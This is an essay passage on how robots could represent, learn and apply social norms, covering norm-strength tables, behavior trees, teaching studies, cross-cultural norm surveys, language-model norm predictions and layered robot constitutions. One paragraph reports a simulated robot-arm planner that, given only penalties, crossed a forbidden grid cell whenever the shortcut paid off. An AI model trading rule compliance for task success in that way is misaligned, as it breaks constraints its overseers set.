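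A designer would have to add two things to this example. The first is a norm for delivering the medication, with a high strength of its own, because a robot that stayed at the front desk all day would also break only the efficiency norm, for a penalty of 0.3. The second is time, because in the table a one-minute wait has the same penalty as a one-hour wait. If the penalty were instead 0.3 for every minute, the robot would wait for one minute (0.3) but interrupt rather than wait for two (0.6), and the result would depend on whether the designer counted in minutes or seconds.

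A planner also has to check prescriptions and prohibitions at different times, although the scale makes them look like simple opposites. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents prohibitions as constraints that hold at all times, such as not emptying an apple orchard, and obligations as goals to pursue over a period. It notes that either kind can be rewritten as the other. Still, a robot can break "don't interrupt" at any moment, whereas it hasn't broken "check on every patient today" until the day is over. A prescription in the norm table therefore needs a deadline before the robot can calculate the penalty for breaking it.

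### Whether strengths can be added

Each plan in the example breaks only one norm, so the robot only has to know which norm is weakest. When a plan breaks several norms, the robot has to add their strengths. Suppose one plan breaks a norm with a strength of 0.7 and another breaks two norms with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. The totals are 0.7 and 0.8, so the robot chooses the first plan. Squaring all the strengths keeps the norms in the same order, but the totals become 0.49 and 0.34, so the robot chooses the second plan. Malle's studies of norm words support the order of the strengths much better than the distances between them, so they can't show which choice is right.

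The upper limit of 1 causes a more serious problem, because even the strongest prohibition carries only twice the penalty of an interruption at 0.5. If leaving a medication cart unlocked has a strength of −1, a robot would leave it unlocked (penalty 1) rather than interrupt three conversations to ask for the key (penalty 1.5). Overlapping norms also distort the sum. If the table contains "announce yourself", "knock" and "be polite", a robot that enters silently may receive three penalties for one omission.

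One remedy is to give some norms strict priority. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), each rule has a weight and a priority, and weights are compared only between rules with the same priority. A shopping robot must leave the store with every item but must not take anything it hasn't bought. The second rule has higher priority, so no number of missing items can justify stealing one. When the robot can't buy both the glasses and the watch, it buys the glasses, leaves the watch behind and can explain which rule it broke. Strict priority can also have bad results, because a robot that always puts privacy first won't tell an emergency team about an unconscious patient's allergy.

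Malle and colleagues mention a cutoff for when a robot should consult a supervisor before trading norms off against each other, such as a norm strength below 0.5. Taken literally, this rule would have the robot ask about mild norms and decide about strong ones by itself. It seems safer to do the reverse and ask before breaking any strong norm, at least when there is time.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much can depend on whether a planner forbids an action or only penalizes it. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had the arm push a cube across a three-by-three grid whose center cell was normally off-limits. One version of the planner discarded every action that it predicted would break a rule. Another added a penalty for each violation, equal to half the length of a cell, so it crossed the center whenever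 the shortcut saved more than that distance. The version with penalties completed the task far more often than it obeyed the rules. A higher penalty might have changed this, but someone would have had to find the right value.

For a hospital, a mixed system is probably best. A short list of prohibitions would have strict priority, with written exceptions for emergencies, and the robot would add up the strengths of ordinary norms only. The designer could check the sums by showing nurses two complete plans and asking which is worse. If the nurses prefer interrupting three conversations to leaving the cart unlocked, but the sums favor leaving it unlocked, the strengths need to change.

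### Behavior trees and exceptions

Norms can be encoded as behavior trees as well as numbers. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) proposes this approach and discusses challenges it leaves unsolved. A behavior tree is a branching plan that the robot works through in a set order. A sequence node carries out its branches one after another, and a fallback node tries its branches in turn until one succeeds. In the design for fetching robots in *Good Things Come in Trees* (2024), the robot first checks whether it has the information it needs. If not, it tries to get it with its sensors and saves it to a shared memory called a blackboard. The robot then moves on to a series of fallback nodes.

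A tree for the medication delivery could look like this:

- Sequence: deliver the medication
  - Check that it is the right patient's medication
  - Fallback: enter the room
    - If someone has collapsed, go straight in
    - If the patient is asleep and the delivery can wait, come back later
    - Otherwise, announce yourself and go in
  - Hand over the medication

A nurse can read this tree and point to the branch that is wrong, which would be hard with a long table of numbers. Designers can also add a branch without rewriting the rest, but they have to decide the order of the branches in advance. The tree puts emergencies before sleep but doesn't show how much more they matter, so it helps little with a conflict nobody anticipated.

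The order is especially important when exceptions have exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. A further exception has it open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. Logicians disagree about how to interpret "unless", and a chain of such clauses can become inconsistent, so the paper replaces the word with explicit if-then-else steps. The robot could first check whether the user is highly distressed and, if so, open the curtains. If not, it would check whether the user is undressed and, if so, refuse. Otherwise, it would open them. People reading these steps may also notice one they disagree with, such as exposing an undressed patient because the patient is upset.

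### The norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues designed the norm-learning game to correct the starting norm base. A teacher from the hospital tells the robot where it is and gives it a task. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, the teacher comments on it, and the robot revises its norms and tries again. The game can reveal three kinds of error.

The robot may mistake the context, for example by planning as if a patient were alone when a doctor is in the room. The teacher then names the right context and points out the features that identify it. The robot may also lack a norm, such as the requirement to get the chief physician's permission before collecting pain medication, and the teacher adds it. Finally, a norm may have the wrong strength. If the robot plans to go through an open door before announcing itself, the teacher says that announcing itself matters more. The robot keeps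 both actions in its norm set and adjusts their strengths.

Such a comment ranks the two actions but doesn't give the robot a number for either. If the robot had 0.6 for going in promptly and 0.4 for announcing itself, raising the second value to 0.61 or to 0.95 would satisfy the teacher equally well, but they would lead to different decisions in other conflicts. The teacher can narrow this down with a graded word, such as "expected" or "required". In this case, the teacher might instead mean only that the robot should announce itself before it goes in. Malle and colleagues point out that the robot would need a language for sequences to represent that, because a strength value can't represent the order of actions.

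In the simplified first version, the teacher states the starting context, the robot has a limited set of actions, and the teacher chooses from a few types of feedback, such as adding a norm or changing its strength. In later versions, the robot would recognize its surroundings, learn new actions and understand ordinary speech.

All of this was a proposal in 2020. Malle and colleagues had collected norms from people but had not tested a robot that planned with the norm table or improved by playing the game. They had no results on whether a dozen teachers would converge on one set of strengths, or whether corrections made in text would work in a real corridor. The game also depends on teachers choosing the right tasks. If no teacher asks the robot to deliver medication to a sleeping patient, nobody will correct its plan for that case.

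### Learning from what people say

Teachers would find it easier to talk to the robot than to fill in a table. The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) converts simple sentences into norms. For each norm, it records the action, the context, the action's status (required, optional or forbidden) and how often people do it. "You should not steal" gives the status and "People sometimes steal" gives the frequency, so the system can learn that an action is common and still forbidden.

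The system recognized all 100 sentences about norms in a test set and wrongly found norms in only four of 135 other sentences. It also answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But Olson and Forbus had written or simplified many of the sentences, and the questions concerned norms that the system had just read. The test shows that the system can extract and store a clearly stated norm, but not that it could follow a nurse's hurried instructions. The system also treats "ought to", "should" and "must" as the same status, so it loses the differences in strength that the norm table needs. It takes "can" to mean optional, which is what "allowed" means in conversation.

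The system gives each statement a default trust of 0.9 and combines the statements with Dempster's rule. For each pair of statements, this rule multiplies the support for every combination of claims, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. In Olson and Forbus's example, a robot hears five remarks about eating on a bus, of which two suggest that it is optional, two that it is forbidden and one that it is required. The resulting support is about 0.48 for optional, 0.48 for forbidden and 0.04 for required. The intervals for these values are less than 0.01 wide, so the robot records almost no uncertainty after only five contradictory remarks.

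The rule also exaggerates small majorities. If three nurses say that an action is required and two say that it is forbidden, the robot's belief that it is required is 0.91, enough for the system to accept it as a norm. A split of 16 to 14 gives 0.99. This makes sense if the speakers are independent, fairly reliable witnesses to a single fact, as when 30 people report whether a light was on. On a ward, however, the robot may need to know how the nurses are split. Sarathy and colleagues' averaging would keep the center near one half, as long as the weights didn't favor late answers.

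A formal theory of learning from testimony, published in 2024, accounts better for who is speaking. It requires that the order of the statements make no difference, that repeating the same evidence add nothing, and that no speaker completely override another. It also assigns each statement a reliability. Suppose one nurse says in private that the robot doesn't have to announce itself, and the robot gives her statement a reliability of 0.8. Another nurse says that it must, but a supervisor is listening, so the robot gives that statement a reliability of only 0.5.

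| | "It must": 0.5 | No information: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **"It doesn't have to": 0.8** | contradiction, 0.4 | not required, 0.4 |
| **No information: 0.2** | required, 0.1 | undecided, 0.1 |

After discarding the contradiction and dividing the rest by 0.6, the robot assigns 0.67 to "not required" and 0.17 to "required", and leaves 0.17 undecided. The belief interval for "required" is [0.17, 0.33]. The robot doesn't need to decide whether the first nurse meant that announcing itself is optional or forbidden, because under the theory it can assign support to both possibilities together.

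The theory's weak point is that listeners estimate a speaker's reliability by asking how often they would speak honestly in the speaker's position. A person can imagine being watched by a supervisor, but a robot has no such experience, and the theory leaves this problem open. The theory is also meant to reveal what people believe, even if their beliefs are immoral, so a robot should not act on the results without separate moral limits.

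### How people choose to teach

Chi and Malle (2023), in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, let people choose between instruction (telling the robot what to do) and evaluation (rating what it did) while they taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting. Of these teachers, 89.5 percent used both, though designers often assume that a teacher will use only one. They adapted their choice to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that growing trust in the robot also affected the choice. The norm-learning game should therefore accept both instructions, such as "announce yourself first", and evaluations, such as "that was rude".

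In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that learns from both instruction and evaluation. They tested it with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 colored cells, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding prohibited colors. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach the goal. A mix of 70 percent instruction and 30 percent evaluation seemed the best compromise.

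The teacher's way of evaluating mattered more than the exact mix. Teachers who judged only the latest action were effective. Teachers who judged long-term consequences produced agents that either reached the goal but broke many norms, or broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues explain that the agent treated each comment as feedback on its latest action. A nurse who says "that will cause trouble later" could confuse a robot in the same way.

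This algorithm stores norms as rewards, as does related work in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*. Malle contributed to the 2022 algorithm, although he and his colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping norms separate from rewards. Rewards are convenient because existing methods can learn them from almost any feedback. But an agent that has learned a low value for red cells has no explicit rule that a nurse could read, question or limit to certain patients.

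Teaching a robot also affects how much the teacher trusts it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it for 15 trials, while it improved from frequent mistakes to nearly flawless behavior. Teachers lost less trust than supervisors after the early mistakes, trusted the robot more with additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement. The researchers controlled the robot's performance, so the additional trust came from teaching and not from better results. Hospital staff who have trained a robot may therefore overestimate how well it will behave in new situations, so someone else should test it before it starts work.

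### From a stated rule to an obeyed one

A robot can have the right rule and still break it. In *NormAct*, AI planners receive an ordinary goal and either no hint about the relevant norm, a hint about its general category or the exact rule. The benchmark scores the goal and the norm separately, so finishing the task doesn't earn a planner credit for compliance. If a planner complies only when given the exact rule, adding that norm to its table may help, but if it breaks even a rule it was given, adding more norms won't. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own robot to test both its table and its behavior.

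Perception is one cause of such failures. In Waldner and colleagues' experiment, a planner that discarded forbidden actions obeyed the rules in 64.7 percent of runs, while one that ignored the rules obeyed them in about 11 percent. The first planner had the correct rules, but it sometimes misjudged where the cube was or where a push would send it. When the researchers added a safety margin for this uncertainty, the robot obeyed the rules in 88.7 percent of runs and also completed the task more often. A robot nurse assistant could use a similar margin by treating a patient as asleep unless it is fairly sure the patient is awake.

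Violations will still happen, so the robot also needs rules for what to do afterward. Waldner and colleagues included a rule that sends the cube to the nearest permitted cell if it enters a forbidden one. This rule also helped when they introduced a new law mid-run that put the robot in violation. A norm table that contains only costs has no such rule. If the robot has already interrupted the doctor, the table doesn't specify whether it should apologize, leave or finish the delivery.

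Norms may also change because a person changes their mind. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use changing norms to constrain an AI agent's plans. In one example, a woman says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children. If she had earlier told it to keep them private, the new instruction should replace the old one, not be averaged with it like a survey answer, because the information is hers. The robot therefore has to store who stated a norm and whether that person has the authority to change it.

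*NormGym* (2026) tests whether an AI model can work out a group's norm for itself. The model moves around a grid with other agents, receives penalties for violations, and after each step reports its best guess at the norm and its confidence. A guess in plain words is easier to correct than a table of numbers. But a single confidence value, unlike a belief interval, doesn't show whether confidence is low because the model has seen very little or because its evidence conflicts. The model should keep observing in the first case and ask someone in the second.

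Even a clearly worded rule can be ambiguous to a machine. In Waldner and colleagues' grid, "stay out of the center cell" could apply to the middle of the cube or to its whole base, and the robot could check its position at intervals or along the entire path. These readings led to very different rates of compliance. A rule against entering an isolation room is similarly ambiguous when a robot stops in the hallway and reaches through the door with a tray. Nurses who answered the survey were thinking of a person walking in, so the designer has to ask them whether reaching in with an arm counts as entering.

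## Whether one moral model could serve everywhere

Sorting the rules for one hospital takes a panel a good deal of work, so it would be convenient to do it once for every robot in the world. "One moral model" can mean at least three things. A robot might follow the same rules in all situations, in a library as well as on a beach. Robots might follow the same rules in all communities, so that a library robot in Lagos behaves like one in Oslo. Or communities might share only a format for writing norms down, or a method for teaching them to robots, and each supply its own norms. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For instance, rules could differ from room to room and still be the same in every country.

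### The case for a single model

One set of rules would make robots predictable. A nurse who changes hospitals, or a patient who falls ill abroad, would already know what to expect. Shared rules would also make it easier to hold manufacturers responsible. A regulator could test one published list instead of a separate list for each of 500 hospitals. After an accident, investigators could compare the robot's behavior with a rule that everybody had been able to read.

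The best argument for using one moral model everywhere is probably that it would protect against bad local norms. In the invented survey about patients over 80, most of the staff wanted the robot to consult the family, and only an attentive panel prevented it. A fixed rule against treating patients differently because of their age would have prevented it even in a hospital with a careless panel.

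A common list might also reassure people who distrust programmers. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 Swedish-speaking adults which mental abilities they wanted in one of six kinds of robot. Of the 84 who left usable comments, 16 raised moral concerns. One pointed out that a surgical robot's morality would depend on its programmer, and asked, "who says that person is right?" A list that people everywhere accept would be a better answer than the programmer's opinion.

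This assumes that people could agree on such a list, which some philosophers have long doubted. John Locke thought that almost every moral principle was disregarded by some society or other, but David Hume thought that people in all nations admire qualities such as courage, friendship and fidelity.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this disagreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and used game theory to identify seven behaviors that they predicted people in every culture would consider good. They then searched an archive of ethnographies for 60 societies, which researchers had chosen to represent humanity as well as possible, and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest about 300 years old.

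The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviors, and 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

| Behavior | Societies with evidence that it is good (of 60) | Something the researchers counted as an example |
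|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | Not trespassing |
| Helping kin | 47 | Giving one's family preferential treatment |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Going to war to defend it |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Seeking revenge for an injury |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obeying people higher in a hierarchy |
| Being brave | 32 | Withstanding pain |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | Compromising over a border |

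This is good evidence against the view that societies share no moral rules, but weaker evidence that all seven rules hold everywhere. The researchers found evidence for 264 of the 420 possible cases (seven behaviors in 60 societies), or 63 percent. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to thin records, because they found more of the rules in societies with more text in the archive. That seems plausible for most of the rules, but the evidence for dividing resources consists of 17 paragraphs about nine societies. At first, a coder who didn't know the hypothesis also agreed poorly with the researchers about this behavior. But the coders never disagreed about whether a passage praised or condemned a behavior.

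In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what would refute the theory. If a society were found that did not respect property, the theory's defenders might still explain the exception by some other form of cooperation, as they did for the Chuuk. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab* lists a 2024 follow-up by Alfano, Cheong and Curry that used machine reading to cover 256 societies.

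A robot's designer would have trouble using the seven rules even if they were all universal. Some don't suit a robot, which has no family to favor and should not take revenge. Respect for superiors could lead a robot to force medication on a patient because a doctor ordered it. The property rule is also a problem, because Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and the things people could own included other people. Societies that all respect property may therefore disagree about what the rule protects, and it has sometimes protected ownership that was wrong.

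Societies also seem to rank the rules differently. Curry and colleagues did not measure this, but they had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that keeping the peace sometimes took priority over the duty to take revenge. They found nine passages in which duties to family and group conflicted. A robot most needs guidance in such conflicts, and a list of shared values doesn't provide it.

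### One set of rules for all situations

A single list of prescriptions would not suit every scene. In the listing task, seven out of eight common prescriptions belonged to just one scene, and many would make no sense elsewhere, such as serving customers in a cave. Prohibitions are better candidates for a shared list, because about half of the 80 places in the scenes' top tens went to prohibitions that appeared in several scenes. Each of these took up at least two places, so there were at most 20 of them.

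They could be the beginnings of a shared core or, as Malle and colleagues suspect, they could show only that people are bad at telling one place's prohibitions from another's. The recognition task can't settle this. More helpful evidence comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, the survey of 90 societies. Its participants rated 15 behaviors, such as arguing, kissing and eating, in each of ten situations, from a funeral to a city bus. Some also said whether a person who disapproved would mainly object that the behavior was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it lacked sense.

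The behavior alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation in how often people chose "vulgar", compared with 40 percent for "inconsiderate" and 21 percent for "lacks sense". Laughing out loud is inconsiderate in a library but not at a party, whereas people who find cursing vulgar seem to find it vulgar nearly anywhere. These respondents had several objections to choose from, so they could not have produced the pattern by saying yes to everything. The pattern suggests that some prohibitions recur because they hold in many places, though it can't show which of Malle's prohibitions do.

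A designer could test whether a rule applies everywhere by looking for exceptions. Respondents might forbid shouting in a library, a boardroom and a restaurant but allow it in a football stadium, which would show that the rule is only for quiet places. The rule against hitting people holds in nearly every setting, with the boxing ring as an exception. If respondents can think of only a few exceptions to a prohibition, and the designer can write them down, it is a reasonable candidate for a core set of rules that applies in all situations.

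Such a core of prohibitions would keep a robot from misbehaving but wouldn't make it useful, because the robot could obey all of them by doing nothing. To deliver Ms. Jones's medication properly, it also needs to know which actions are required in her room.

### One set of rules for all communities

The best-known comparison of moral judgments across countries is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People around the world tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But these preferences varied in strength. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries than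 in a cluster that included most of Latin America.

These results give reason not to assume one worldwide ranking of values, but they are of little use in designing a robot that delivers medication. Visitors had to choose who would die, and could not answer that a car should ignore people's ages. They also volunteered, so they may not represent their countries.

The survey of everyday norms is closer to what a social robot needs, and its results are more favorable to a single model. Ratings differed far more between situations than between societies. For example, Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) that people all over the world consider it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate on a walk down the street.

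The remaining differences follow a pattern. Societies that put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms overall. The researchers measured this priority on a scale on which Ethiopia had the lowest score (−1.9) and Sweden the highest (1.3). Each additional point went with acceptability ratings that were 0.28 higher, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The predicted difference between the two countries is therefore:

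(1.3 + 1.9) × 0.28 ≈ 0.9 points

This difference is about one step on the six-step scale that respondents used. Whether it matters depends on where a behavior falls on the scale. If people in one country rate a behavior at 2.2 and people in another at 1.3, a robot can do it in both. If the ratings are 0.4 and −0.5, the same difference makes the behavior just acceptable in the first country and unacceptable in the second. A designer with a limited budget for local surveys should therefore spend it on behaviors near the middle of the scale.

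The more individualistic and less individualistic halves of the sample agreed closely about which behaviors raise which concerns, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. As with the seven cooperative rules, people seem to share many of their reasons but give them different weight. Less individualistic societies were stricter in general, and the gap was larger for vulgar behavior than for inconsiderate behavior. So some of the prohibitions that generalize best across situations may vary most between countries.

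The survey probably makes societies look more alike than they are. The researchers needed behaviors and situations that made sense in all 90 societies, and asked local collaborators to report any that didn't, so a custom found in only one society, such as a particular way of honoring ancestors, could not appear. Participants were volunteers with an average age of 27, and at least 55 percent were students. Ethics reviewers also required the team to leave out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so some data are missing in places where norms may be especially strict.

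Societies also differ in how they respond to a violation. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, found that people considered gossip more appropriate in countries where they considered physical confrontation and social ostracism less appropriate. A robot could therefore correctly recognize that a visitor has broken a rule but still respond inappropriately. A public reprimand may be acceptable in one hospital, while in another it would be better to tell a nurse quietly.

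Even a worldwide list would need regular revision. The researchers compared their results for 22 societies with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Most norms had changed little. But crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to headphones had become more acceptable in nearly all. Flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most. Because many of these changes went in the same direction almost everywhere, a central team could send some corrections to all robots without waiting for each community to report them.

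### Language models as a single source of norms

A general-purpose language model is the closest existing thing to a single moral model. Engineers can put the same model in every robot, describe a situation to it and ask about actions that nobody has listed. This works well on average for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, GPT-4.5 came closer to Americans' average ratings of 555 pairs of a behavior and a situation than any of the 555 participants did. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers asked it to predict the average but asked people for their own ratings.

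The mistakes are more worrying for a designer than the averages. People rated the acceptability of reading in church at 6.43 on a scale from 0 to 9, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. The researchers suspect that people had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model treated reading as a private distraction. Two of the three other models also rated it much too low. All four underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble at the movies, perhaps because mumbling is usually seen as a fault, but in a movie theater it is the considerate way to talk.

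Asking several models is therefore a poor substitute for asking people. The researchers found correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between the models' errors. If the errors were equally large, averaging four models with those correlations would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were unrelated. Robots that all used a single model would also make the same mistakes everywhere, while robots using separate local lists would at least make different ones.

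Models do much worse across countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares four models with the survey of 90 societies, measuring how large the predicted differences between societies were and whether they followed the right pattern.

| Model | Size of predicted differences, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Squared error, relative to using the world average |
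|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it. It compares the model's estimates with a much simpler method, which gives every society the same worldwide average for each behavior. If c is the size of the predicted differences as a proportion of the real ones, and r is the correlation, then:

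relative squared error = 1 − 2rc + c²

A value of 1 means that the model's knowledge of particular societies adds nothing. For GPT-5, the value is 1 − 2(0.27)(0.49) + 0.49², or about 0.98. The formula ignores any error in a model's overall level, which a designer could correct with the survey, and its inputs are averages over 150 scenarios. Even so, for a typical everyday behavior, a designer who has the worldwide average would gain little by asking one of these models about a particular country. Doubling the predicted differences, which are about half the right size, would make the predictions worse. With c at 1 and r still at 0.27, the relative error rises to 1.46, because the enlarged differences are often in the wrong direction.

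The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting than on talking and reading a newspaper, where they did badly. This may be because people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behavior. The poor results on talking are a problem for hospital robots, which will often need to talk.

Prompts in the local language helped a little, but the models still predicted too little difference between societies. None of the four reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. When the answers were compared with surveyed norms instead, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies.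 A robot that relies on such a model may therefore follow the model's predictions of American norms if its designers don't specify where it will be used.

The survey volunteers' answers are an imperfect standard, and newer models may do better. The researchers also can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. For now, a designer can use a language model to suggest questions for a local survey, but should not substitute its answers for the community's.

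### Robot constitutions and norm datasets

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model uses to judge a proposed action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a way to write such lists automatically and a test for them, the ASIMOV benchmark. The researchers used pictures of real places and hospital reports of injuries to generate situations that a robot should avoid. According to the conference version of the paper, the benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

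With the best constitution, which came from data, the AI model's judgments matched human ones 84.3 percent of the time. It did better than constitutions written by people and than having none. The result fits the idea behind the listing task, that many concrete cases are a better source of rules than a few principles. But the model's judgments still differed from people's in about one case in six, and agreement on hazards doesn't show that a robot will behave politely.

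Later versions of the benchmark also concentrate on physical safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models understand that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, watches its surroundings, judges what is physically possible and asks people for clarification. Google also reports that its model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear.

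There is a strong case that safety rules like these should hold in all communities, because hot coffee burns children in every country. Their details may still need local adjustment. A robot that stops whenever someone is nearby could be sensible in a warehouse, but in a busy hospital corridor it would stop too often to reach its destination. None of these tests would detect failures of courtesy, such as a robot entering patients' rooms without speaking.

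Datasets of situational norms cover more of ordinary life, but they have the same problem with local content as language models do. NormBank's annotators were in the United States, so a hospital in Phnom Penh should not copy their answers. The hospital could still give the same kind of task to Cambodian nurses, who could supply norms that American annotators have never heard of.

### One format, or one way of learning

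Malle's definition of a norm includes the community, along with the context and the action, so one database can hold norms from Lagos and Oslo without contradiction. The format must still allow additions. In some languages, the polite way to announce yourself depends on the age and rank of the person you are speaking to, so a hospital using such a language would have to record whom the robot is addressing as well as what it should do.

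In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews raise a deeper objection to looking for one system behind all norms. They argue that people probably follow norms through a mixture of mechanisms, which vary from norm to norm and from person to person. They cite other researchers' distinction between four motives for conforming. One visitor may be quiet in a library because she copies people who seem to know the place, another because he wants them to think well of him, a third because she feels that others' expectations oblige her, and a fourth because he believes it is wrong to disturb readers.

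This is not a serious problem for a shared format, because the format describes what a community does and demands, whatever its members' motives. Westra and Andrews allow that norms may form a useful category at the level of the community. The objection is a bigger problem for a single method of learning. A robot that learned only from reprimands would miss norms that people maintain by imitation, and one that learned only by watching would miss most prohibitions. Communities could share a set of methods, such as listing, yes-or-no questions and correction by teachers, and each could choose the mixture that suits it.

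### A small core with local rules

A layered design would combine the parts of a single model that hold up best. Written constitutions would lend themselves to it. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, the researchers count it as an advantage that people can read and modify such texts, so a hospital could add its own rules to a shared one. For hospital robots, the layers might look like this:

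| Layer | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | Don't injure people. Don't use force on a patient who refuses treatment. Don't treat patients worse because of age, sex or origin. When a serious matter is unclear, ask. | A public body that includes patients and publishes its reasons |
| Shared format | Each norm has a community, a context, an action, a strength and a list of exceptions | A standards organization |
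| Local norms | How to announce yourself, whom to greet first, how loudly to speak at night | The hospital's own panel |

Local norms could add to the core or make it stricter, but could not cancel it. One hospital could have its robot speak at the patient's door, and another could have its robot wait until a relative waves it in. But if Ms. Jones refuses her medication, neither robot would force her to take it, even if the staff of one hospital would approve. Neither hospital could adopt the rule about patients over 80, because it conflicts with the core.

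For ordinary behavior, situations matter more than societies, so a hospital could start its local list with worldwide ratings and change the ones that its own staff and patients reject. It would then have to collect only the norms that no worldwide survey includes.

Critics could object that the core is either too vague or too controversial. Almost everyone accepts "don't injure people" when the rule doesn't specify whether a painful injection counts. Once the core defines injury and lists exceptions, some communities will disagree with it. For example, the rule about refusing treatment needs an exception for patients who can't make decisions, and countries differ in who decides for them. The core could leave that question to national law, but each question it leaves out makes it less universal. This is a good reason to keep the core short and mostly about physical harm, where agreement is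 likely to be widest.

It is also unclear who should write the core. A global survey would favor large countries if it gave each person equal weight, and small ones if it gave each country equal weight. A robot company could act faster than any public body, but that would raise the commenter's question about the programmer on a much larger scale. Whoever writes the core should not include a rule merely because every society follows it. Like the hospital's panel, they need reasons that the people burdened by the rule could accept.

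The local layer has the opposite weakness, because people within one community disagree and a community is not the same as a country. A hospital in London may have nurses from 30 countries and patients from more. The robot should not guess a patient's norms from her name or appearance, because that would be stereotyping and often wrong. It should instead follow the hospital's norms by default and let patients state their own preferences, for example about whether it may enter when they are alone.

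A layered model also loses some of the accountability that made a single model attractive. The manufacturer would have to retest the core with every local list, because two rules that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, the core might require a robot to ask when a serious matter is unclear, while a local norm forbids it to speak during prayers. A robot that finds the wrong drug on its tray during prayers might then wait in silence. Software could check each new list for such conflicts before the hospital installs it. The robot should also record which layer decided each action, so that investigators know whether to question the manufacturer, the hospital or the body that wrote the core.
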